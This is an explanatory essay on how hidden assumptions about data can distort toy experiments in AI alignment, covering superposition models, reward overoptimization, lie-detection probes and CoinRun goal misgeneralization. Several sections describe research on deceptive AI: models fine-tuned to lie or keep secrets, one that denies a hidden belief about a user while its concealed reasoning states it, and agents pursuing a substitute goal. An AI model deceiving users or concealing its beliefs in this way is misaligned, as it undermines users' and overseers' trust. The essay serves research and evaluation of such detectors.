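# Hidden assumptions about data in toy alignment experiments

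## Toy experiments in alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of its experimental evidence comes from toy experiments, which are studies in a small or artificial setting whose data, task or model the researcher builds in order to learn about larger systems. The model can be as small as a network with fifteen adjustable numbers, but it can also be a full-sized language model that researchers have trained to keep a secret. The target setting is the real system and data that the researcher wants to learn about, such as a commercial chatbot and its ordinary users.

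### Why researchers build their own settings

The behaviour that most worries alignment researchers is rare or has not appeared in a form that anyone can study. In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about AI systems that actively trick their training process or their operators. They attributed this partly to the several abilities such a failure requires at once, including deceptive reasoning and the model's understanding of its own situation. There is also a selection problem, because a model that deceives well evades detection and so never enters anyone's collection of known deceivers.

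Two years later, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) pointed to early signs that models can scheme, but still argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same gap for highly capable misaligned models. Researchers therefore make their own examples. They know the model is deceptive because they designed it to be, or because they built in a way to check, such as a scratchpad hidden from the training process.

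Researchers who study the inside of large models face a different problem. If a method indicates that a model represents some concept in some place, they have no known answer to check it against. In a setting they built, they put the concept there themselves and can compare. Even where people could supply the right answer, hiring them may cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a model because detecting small effects required a very large number of judgements.

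People disagree about how much a built example can teach. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a scale of realism. At the bottom, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. Higher up, the behaviour appears in a training set-up that favours it, then in ordinary training, and at the top it appears even though the developers trained against it. Only examples near the top give much evidence of how likely the behaviour is. One commenter on the post objected that experiments in which researchers "spoonfeed" the model the ingredients of misbehaviour reveal little about what it would do unaided. Another thought it useful to measure how much pushing a behaviour needs.

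Toy experiments in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, have a more modest defence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their artificial benchmark a lower-bound test. It satisfies every assumption the tested method was designed around, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. That seems right for failures, but a pass shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

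### A tiny network with made-up features

A neural network processes its input layer by layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations. When a language model reads the word "bank", for example, the activations at that word can depend on whether the sentence is about money or a river.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that the embedding has a direction for gender. The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively preferred one. In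 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change what the model does.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In two dimensions, for example, five features can point to the corners of a pentagon, though they can't all be at right angles to each other. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, some of the others look slightly active too. Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, though Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

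Elhage and colleagues wanted to know when a network stores features this way. For that they needed a list of the true features, which nobody has for a real network, so they made the features up. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature by definition. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and rebuilds it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the error

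$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

in which $I_i$ sets how much feature $i$ matters. One version has 20 features and 5 dimensions. After training, the answer is there to read in the matrix $W$. Its column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. The length of that column is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't, and the angles between columns give the overlap.

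Nobody can read a large model like this, so researchers use tools that estimate the directions. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. Ideally, the autoencoder would rewrite the activation for "golden retriever" as the sum of a direction for dogs, a direction for the breed and a handful of others.

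Again, only a toy model can show whether the learned directions are the true ones. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a sparse autoencoder's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models. For one such model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. They train sparse autoencoders on these activations, match each learned direction to a known one, and measure how closely the pairs align.

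### A reward model with a known true score

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to score how good an answer is. For example, developers show people two summaries of the same article and record which one they prefer. From many thousands of these comparisons, the reward model learns to score the preferred kind higher. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Alternatively, they can use best-of-*n* sampling, which takes less compute. They generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score.

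The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model can become very good at scoring highly at the expense of what people want. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. To measure it, they needed a true score to compare with the proxy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and defined good answers as those it scored highly. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score along the way. With human judges, each measurement of the true score would have required new labels.

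### A language model that lies on request

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as dishonesty. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the model's answer as a lie if the sum passes a threshold. Training and testing a probe both require labeled examples of lies and honest answers.

The quick way to get lies from a model is to ask for them. Cooney and colleagues gave a model each trivia question twice, once with an instruction that encourages honesty and once with one that induces lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction, which they took as evidence that it knew the right answer and was lying when it gave another. The test set holds about 5,000 samples, built from 64 honest and 64 lie-inducing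 instructions.

A common way to score a detector on such a set is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. If we replace the honest answer that scored 0.5 with an easier one that scores 0.3, the AUROC rises to 1 even though the probe hasn't changed, because AUROC depends on the examples as well as the detector.

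The slower way to get a model to lie is to train it to. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset, such as medical conversations, to change its behaviour. Researchers sometimes fine-tune a language model to have an unwanted or unusual behaviour so that they can study it. They call the result a model organism, a term from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 model organisms. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, one had learned to prefer cats, and others had learned to play a guessing game in which they had to keep a word such as "gold" secret.

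Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms for lie detection. One of them acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When asked directly whether it believes the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information, but its written reasoning, which the user would not normally see, states the belief.

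### What the researcher decides about the data

Before running any of these experiments, researchers have to decide which inputs occur, how often they occur and occur together, where the labels come from, and who writes the examples. Each decision fixes a data assumption, which is a property of the inputs, labels or examples that holds in the experiment because of how the researcher made or chose the data.

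The tiny network's inputs contain only the listed features. Gao and colleagues drew their prompts from a broad range of written instructions for language models. In the work by Cooney and colleagues, the prompted lies all answer trivia questions, so each concerns a fact that anyone can check, and none concerns the model's own plans.

Even when toy data consists only of random numbers, researchers have to choose how often features occur, which occur together, and what values they take. Three studies made different choices, though the data in all three is meant to resemble the inside of a real network. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features the same sparsity, and in their basic set-up each feature switches on independently of the rest. An active feature takes a uniformly distributed value, a choice they call "arbitrary" in a footnote, adding that an exponential or power-law distribution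 would also be natural. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses an exponential distribution but keeps the features independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drop independence, arguing that features in real networks rarely have it. Their features range from common to very rare, some tend to fire together, and many form a hierarchy, so that a "golden retriever" feature can fire only when "dog" does.

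In the lying experiment, the same decision concerns the ratio of honest to lying samples. Each question appears once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, so the two kinds of sample are roughly equal in number. A deployed assistant presumably lies much less often.

Labels are easiest to get in the tiny network, where the input is its own label. The gold reward model always labels the answer with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. When Gao and colleagues added some randomness to the labels, the results were noisier. Human judges disagree with each other and with themselves, so using clean labels is a choice too. Labeling an answer as a lie requires inferring what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues see this as the most troublesome case. A model instructed to play a deceptive character may not intend to deceive anyone. Some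 prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

The remaining issue is who or what wrote the data. A random number generator produced the inputs of the tiny network. In the reward experiment, a language model wrote the answers that the gold model compared. To make the training data for their model organisms, Cooney and colleagues described the hidden behaviour, then Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions for each organism, the base model answered them while following the description, and GPT-5.5 edited the answers for consistency. Text produced this way may well have a distinctive style that a detector could pick up.

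Researchers can't avoid making these decisions about the data, and most of them probably matter little for any given conclusion. But a decision can be a hidden assumption, meaning that the conclusion depends on it although the study neither varies it nor names it as a condition. An equally plausible alternative might then reverse the conclusion. Elhage and colleagues openly acknowledged the gap between their toy setting and the target setting, writing that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Anyone who wants to use a toy result in a safety argument, a structured case that an AI system is acceptably safe, has to justify applying it to the target setting, and first needs to know which choices about the data the conclusion depends on.

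## What makes a data assumption hidden, and what counts as a reversal

Whether a choice about data causes trouble depends on the conclusion that researchers draw. Let $C$ be the conclusion and $P$ the distribution of the data, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. Let $A$ be some property of $P$, for example that features occur independently of each other. $A$ is a hidden assumption of $C$ if all of the following hold:

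- $C$ depends on $A$, so data that lacks $A$ but is otherwise similar would not support $C$ as the researchers stated it.
- The researchers did not vary $A$.
- They did not state $A$ as a condition of $C$.
- The target setting may lack $A$.

Most papers contain many descriptions of their data, such as "We sampled the features independently." A description like this is different from a condition, such as "This result requires independent features."

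Mathematical proofs can also rely on hidden assumptions. In a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Many other solids also give 2, which suggests a general law, but a solid shaped like a square picture frame gives 0. The philosopher Gregory Currie, discussing Imre Lakatos's work on how such conjectures develop, considers counterexamples that refute a theorem without refuting any of its stated premises. The proof must then rely on a "hidden lemma", which mathematicians have to add to the theorem as a condition. Experimenters can likewise change $C$ to "$C$, provided that $A$", which is a weaker claim but often still useful.

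### A probe that gets worse without changing

Suppose a language model answers factual questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, and a probe scores each answer. Higher scores should mean that the answer is true. Let $T$ be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. Let $K$ be +1 if the answer complies with the model's instructions and −1 if it doesn't. The score is

$$s = 0.5\,T + K + \varepsilon$$

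where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The probe therefore responds twice as strongly to compliance as to truth, but the researchers see only the scores.

To find the AUROC, compare a random true answer with a random false one. The difference between their scores is

$$s_1 - s_0 = 1 + (K_1 - K_0) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)$$

and the combined noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. For a fixed value of $K_1 - K_0$, the true answer wins with probability $\Phi\big((1 + K_1 - K_0)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$.

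If every instruction asks for honesty, an answer complies exactly when it is true, so $K = T$ and $K_1 - K_0 = 2$. The AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$.

Now suppose that half of the instructions ask for honesty and half for lies, and that the model is equally likely to tell the truth under either. Compliance then carries no information about truth. $K_1 - K_0$ is 2 in a quarter of pairs, 0 in half of them and −2 in the remaining quarter, which gives

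$$\tfrac14\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac14\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.246 + 0.380 + 0.060 \approx 0.69.$$

If every instruction asks for a lie, then $K = -T$ and the difference $K_1 - K_0$ is always −2. The AUROC is $\Phi(-1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.24$, so false answers tend to score higher than true ones.

The probe's weights are 0.5 and 1 throughout. Researchers who tested it only under honest instructions would report an excellent truth detector, on the hidden assumption that compliance and truth go together. Real probes can fail this way. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fitted a probe only on cases that called for the truth and got an AUROC of 0.006 on cases where the model had learned to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset in which the model's standing instructions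 alone reveal whether an answer is true.

### Flipped verdicts, vanished effects and narrower claims

Changing $A$ can weaken a conclusion to different degrees. The conclusion reverses if the new data supports the opposite one, as when the AUROC is 0.24. The effect disappears if the new data supports neither conclusion. The claim may also still hold, but over a narrower range than the researchers stated.

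All of these can happen to the same probe. Let $q$ be the share of answers for which $K = T$, and let it be the same for true and false answers. The AUROC is then

$$q^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2q(1-q)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) + (1-q)^2\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

At $q = 0.9$ it is still 0.94, so the claim that the probe detects truth holds as long as instructions mostly call for honesty. It falls to 0.5 at $q \approx 0.27$, where the effect disappears, and below that the conclusion reverses. A critic who points out that $K$ need not equal $T$ therefore also has to say what replaces that assumption, because the outcome depends on it.

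A flip counts as a reversal only if the replacement assumption is at least as plausible for the target setting as the original. Otherwise critics could overturn any result by inventing implausible data. Data with $K = -T$ would be implausible if the target were a quiz assistant that nobody asks to lie, but it is the most important data if the probe is meant to catch models that lie because someone told them to.

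### How hidden assumptions differ from related problems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes an idealised model as one that deliberately simplifies or distorts something complicated to make it easier to handle or understand, as when physicists assume a frictionless plane. By the entry's test, this is safe if a real system's behaviour gets closer to the ideal behaviour as the system gets closer to the ideal. The probe passes this test near $q = 1$, where going from 100% to 90% agreement does little harm. Unlike a hidden assumption, a declared idealisation is known to readers, who can ask whether their own case is close enough.

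Calling a whole set-up a toy is a weaker kind of declaration. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) say they study agents in "a deliberately controlled toy setting", where the agents learn to find coloured shapes in mazes, and they vary the training across over 100 histories. But readers can't tell from the label "toy" which properties of the mazes a given conclusion depends on, so the label doesn't declare every property.

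Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can make a model fail, but a conclusion that states its conditions remains correct. A hidden assumption is a gap in an argument, and it can exist even when no model is used on new data. In superposition experiments, for example, researchers train a new network for each choice of data, but a conclusion about how networks store features may still hold for only some of those choices.

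Results also differ by chance, because training usually starts from random numbers and a different random seed gives a different model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of small language models trained from different seeds drift apart early in training and never fully reconverge. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, reports mostly consistent training with some outliers. Repeating an experiment reveals this variation but not a hidden assumption, because every repeat uses data with the same property. For example, collecting a million more answers under honest instructions would only confirm the 0.98.

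Separating training and test data more carefully doesn't help either, because even a perfectly separate test set will usually have property $A$ if it comes from the same source. Careful separation does prevent leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes leakage as a leading cause of errors in applications of machine learning.

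The closest related concept is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models can behave very differently on data from other sources. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an outbreak, the data determines only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. A rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days and a rate of 0.25 with a period of 20 days both give 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the full model predicts that about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second.

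D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where a misleading feature really does improve predictions on the training data. In a structural failure, identically trained models should share the same defect, whereas models from an underspecified procedure may diverge. They built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British test data. The predictors' performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and was hardly predicted by their performance on the British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

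A hidden assumption doesn't require either problem, since the probe in the example is a single fixed formula that nobody retrains, but they can occur together. If $K = T$ throughout the training data, training can't distinguish a truth probe from a compliance probe, which is underspecification. A researcher who then calls the result a truth probe is relying on a hidden assumption.

### The coin at the end of the level

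CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to study how agents that learn from reward cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and collecting it is the only way to earn a reward. The team found that even with thousands of training levels, agents overfit, doing noticeably better on those levels than on new ones.

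The new levels also had the coin at the far right. Cobbe and colleagues described this but did not limit their conclusion to such levels. They probably didn't need to, because they found overfitting on a similar scale in a harder variant of the game that scatters several coins across each level.

The coin's position matters a great deal for another conclusion, that a successful agent has learned to seek coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin at the end and then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

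An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it often, which can make the failure look milder than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come entirely from the standard agent avoiding hazards better. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

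Langosco and colleagues also relaxed the assumption, and found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. So it's hard to guess in advance how much variety the data needs.

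Langosco and colleagues set out to study the correlation between the coin and the end of the level, so it is not a hidden assumption in their work. It would be a hidden assumption in a study that tested agents only on levels with the coin at the end and concluded that they seek coins. High scores on such levels are poor evidence for that conclusion. In two of the three environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents from every training method earned high reward on levels where the intended goal and its substitute coincide, including agents that pursued the substitute on other levels.

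*Understanding RL Vision*, an interpretability study of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, is a less clear case. Its analysis indicated that the agent used coins, among other objects, to estimate its future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's estimate was high at the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The finding that the agent used coins may therefore hold only for coins by the end wall, although the two teams trained separate agents.

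Researchers who expose one such correlation still have to look out for others. In ordinary levels, an agent that has learned to "go right" behaves the same as one that has learned to "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right".

To demonstrate a reversal, however, researchers have to change one property and keep the rest fixed, so two studies that disagree aren't enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. But the two studies used different objects and colours, among other differences, and the results alone don't show which difference is responsible.

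### Footnotes and unknown dependencies

Whether an assumption is hidden when a paper mentions it in a footnote but not in the abstract depends on what the footnote says. Elhage and colleagues call their feature values arbitrary in a footnote, which discloses a choice but not whether any conclusion depends on it. If a footnote states that a result fails without $A$, then $A$ is not hidden in that paper. It becomes hidden when someone quotes the abstract's unqualified claim in a safety argument. I think both the abstract and the person who quoted it are at fault, but the missing condition does the damage in the safety argument.

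People disagree about what counts as disclosure. In Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), two coders judged whether 30 interpretability papers disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims. Neither coder found a section devoted to these assumptions in any paper. They agreed in only 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, partly because they differed over whether informal remarks about limitations count. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so the audit measures what a hurried reader would see and misses anything in a footnote.

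An assumption counts as hidden even if nobody could have known it mattered. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Before anyone noticed this, any conclusion about the network's ability to recognise cancer depended on the ink. I use the broad definition because someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know whether the conclusion is right, regardless of whether the researchers could have spotted the problem. Limiting the term to assumptions they should have spotted would make sense for judging the researchers.

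### The objection that everything is an assumption

Every experiment makes many assumptions. The CoinRun agents, for example, trained with particular graphics and obstacles and a set time limit. If any such detail could count as a hidden assumption, a critic could make this criticism of every published result, and the criticism would be meaningless.

A property of the data counts as an assumption only if changing it changes the verdict and there is reason to doubt that the target setting has it. Most properties fail at least one of these tests. The probe example assumes Gaussian noise, and real noise may well have another shape. But switching to uniform noise of the same variance only changes the three AUROCs from 0.98, 0.69 and 0.24 to 0.99, 0.68 and 0.25, so the shape of the noise hardly matters here. The language of the questions might matter more, but if the probe is for an English-language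 service and the researchers tested it in English, there is little reason to doubt that the language will be the same.

A critic therefore has to name the property, show that the verdict changes, and give a reason to think the target may lack that property. Defenders can dispute each step with evidence. The last step is the hardest to settle when the target is a future AI system, because nobody has its data yet and reasonable people will disagree about what that data will look like.

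The reply limits what critics can object to, but it does not guarantee that a result is free of hidden assumptions. Sensitivity analyses can reveal some of these assumptions, but only those about properties that someone thinks to vary.

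## Assuming that features are sparse and uncorrelated

Whether overlap between two features in superposition does harm depends on how often they occur together. Researchers who generate toy data at random usually make features independent. From such data, Elhage and colleagues (2022) concluded that overlap is a kind of noise, which networks keep small and filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on words from real text and found that overlap can also help (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026).

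### Overlap as noise

With $f$ for the list of $d$ feature values and $m$ for the number of hidden dimensions, the tiny network from the 2022 paper computes

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W f + b).$$

The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $W^TW$ is the inner product of the directions for features $i$ and $j$. It is zero if the directions are at right angles. Otherwise, some of feature $j$ leaks into the reconstruction of feature $i$.

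Elhage and colleagues list three main assumptions about their data: features are rare, they outnumber the network's $m$ dimensions, and some matter more than others. They justify each assumption and test a wide range of sparsity levels. When every feature is always active, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, and superposition appears only as features become rarer. The basic set-up also makes features independent, but they don't list this as an assumption.

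Rarity and independence together explain why overlap looks like noise. If features are rare enough and independent, nearly every input that isn't empty has a single active feature. When that feature has the value 1, the loss, summed over the possible cases, is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network reproduces the active feature better. The second sum is the interference, which comes from the active feature leaking into the outputs for other features. A negative leak adds no error because the ReLU turns it into zero, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive leak. But a leak can never reduce the error, because every other feature is absent and its output should be zero.

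The network therefore does best by spreading the directions out. With 400 equally important and equally rare features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of opposite directions, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, which give each feature 1/2, 2/3, 2/5 and 3/4 of a dimension respectively. These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel each other. The team suspected that the pattern was "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

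### Storing two features in one number

A small example shows why independence matters. Suppose each of two features has the value 1 in 5% of inputs and 0 in the rest, and the network must store both in a single number $h$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) considers giving them opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU then reads the first feature from positive values of $h$ and the second from negative values. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network reads both as absent.

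The network could also drop one feature, or give both the same direction and reconstruct each as the average of the two. Averaging is exact when both features are present or both are absent, but it returns 0.5 for each when only one is present. The table gives the expected squared error of each option without a bias, first for independent features and then for features that occur together in 4% of inputs.

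| How the network uses its one number | Independent | Usually together |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one feature, drops the other | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Opposite directions | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| Same direction | 0.048 | 0.010 |

Opposite directions are by far the best choice for independent features and the worst for correlated ones, even though each feature is equally rare in both cases. When correlated features share a direction, the leak from one is useful because its presence is good evidence for the other. But in a network this small, sharing a direction makes the two features impossible to distinguish from $h$.

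Rarity also matters. If the features are independent but each is present in half of all inputs, the shared direction has an error of 0.25 and the other two options each have an error of 0.5. Shi and colleagues describe a similar regime that Tom McGrath calculated for the 2022 model without a bias, where the directions of two common, important features can align even though the features are uncorrelated.

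### Words in place of random numbers

Prieto and colleagues used bags of words to get realistic correlations while still knowing the true features. A bag of words records which words occur in a passage and ignores their order. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and its entry for a word is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in them. This gave about 1.6 million training samples. Each word is one feature, so its direction can still be read from $W$.

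In this network, the reconstruction of word $i$ has two parts inside the ReLU, apart from the bias:

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|W_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}}+b_i\Big).$$

Consider first a network without the ReLU, and measure each feature relative to its average. The best such network projects the data onto its top $m$ principal components, the directions along which it varies most. If the data varies along no more than $m$ directions, the reconstruction is perfect, so signal and interference must add up to $f_i$. The interference is then

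$$(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,f_i ,$$

which is proportional to the feature itself. If $\|W_i\|^2$ is 0.3, for example, the word supplies 30% of its own value and the other words supply the remaining 70%.

Real text only approximately follows a small number of patterns, so some error remains. This error can make an absent word look present, and the ReLU and a negative bias are still useful for preventing that. The same network can therefore arrange words so that much of the interference helps, and filter out the interference that does harm.

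### Why small weights favour helpful overlap

Two aspects of training make a network more likely to use the correlations. One is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If a network filters out interference as noise, each word's output has to come entirely from its own input, which requires $\|W_i\|^2 \approx 1$. The squared weights of $d$ represented words then add up to about $d$. If the network instead uses the correlations by projecting onto $m$ dimensions, they add up to exactly $m$. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, weight decay therefore penalises filtering about ten times as much as projection.

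The other is a tight bottleneck, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. This widens the gap between the two totals and leaves less room to keep directions apart. When Prieto and colleagues used 200 dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the team added weight decay.

The argument compares two ideal solutions, though a network that filters but drops most of the words would also have small weights. The argument shows which solution the pressure favors, but not where a network switches from one to the other. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

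Switching to text also changes more than the correlations, because words differ greatly in frequency and their values are all 0 or 1. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the correlations. It used twelve artificial features arranged in a ring, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 account, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. So the 2022 account can hold even on correlated data if the network has enough dimensions.

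### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". A network with 1,000 dimensions arranged the twelve months in a circle, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with. When "December" is present, the network reconstructs "Christmas" more strongly. If all the months occur together, as they might in a table of dates, their contributions to that reconstruction nearly cancel.

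Prieto and colleagues then tested whether recovering the months requires a ReLU. They trained a linear decoder, which recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. No two months' directions were at right angles. The team uses the term linear superposition when features' directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover the features. In non-linear superposition, no linear decoder recovers them well enough.

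"Beatles" is too rare a word to get a nearly independent direction. When it is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In 81% of the validation samples that contain it, the network reconstructs it better in context than alone, because related words contribute to the reconstruction. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the bias suppress the false signal. This reliance on related words makes the network worse at reconstructing words in unusual contexts. For example, it reconstructs "mbar", a unit of air pressure, with the help of words such as "barometric", but fails to reconstruct it in an unusual context.

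Overall, the counts suggest that filtering is more common than helpful overlap. In a network with 800 dimensions and an $R^2$ threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 words were in non-linear superposition. Some of the 522 may not involve helpful overlap, because a linear decoder can also read a word whose direction is nearly orthogonal to the rest, and some words in these networks do have such directions. The months and the Beatles are better evidence for helpful overlap, because the team directly examined the overlap or the effect of context in those cases.

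These arrangements can also mislead people about what a network has stored. Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still fell into sensible clusters. In effect, the network had learned that a word was related to medicine before it could reliably represent the word itself.

The passage length used for the bag-of-words data is also debatable. Longer passages make more words occur together, and Prieto and colleagues found that this increased the share of the network's output that a linear decoder could reproduce. They varied the length, and they found similar clusters and circles in a second text collection and in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. But the transformer's task was to report which words had appeared so far, so tracking which words occur together directly helped with its task too. The arrangement of features in a model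 that predicts the next word may have different causes.

### What the 2022 paper had already tested

Elhage and colleagues varied the correlation between features, so independence isn't a hidden assumption of the original paper. They found that a network tends to put correlated features at right angles. If it has too few dimensions for that, it places them close together, so that they interfere positively. With fewer dimensions still, it merges them into a single direction. In one experiment with three correlated pairs, the features formed a hexagon with the two features in each pair side by side, and each pair merged as the features became more common. The team described superposition and principal components as complementary strategies.

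Prieto and colleagues reply in a footnote that these pairs were too simple to reveal the effect. The two features in a pair were always present or absent together, but their values when present were independent. For rare features, this gives a correlation of about 0.75 within a pair and almost none between pairs. No small set of patterns covers all six features, so a network without enough room has to merge paired features until it can't distinguish them. In text, by contrast, a topic or a season affects many words at once. A network can use these shared patterns while keeping the words distinct, as it does when it arranges the twelve months in a circle.

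The reply convincingly explains why the earlier experiment missed the circles, but it doesn't refute the earlier paper. Prieto and colleagues call the standard account incomplete, and their networks still use filtering for most of the words they represent well. The claim that interference is noise still holds for features that are rare and only weakly correlated. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less certain that the geometry would.

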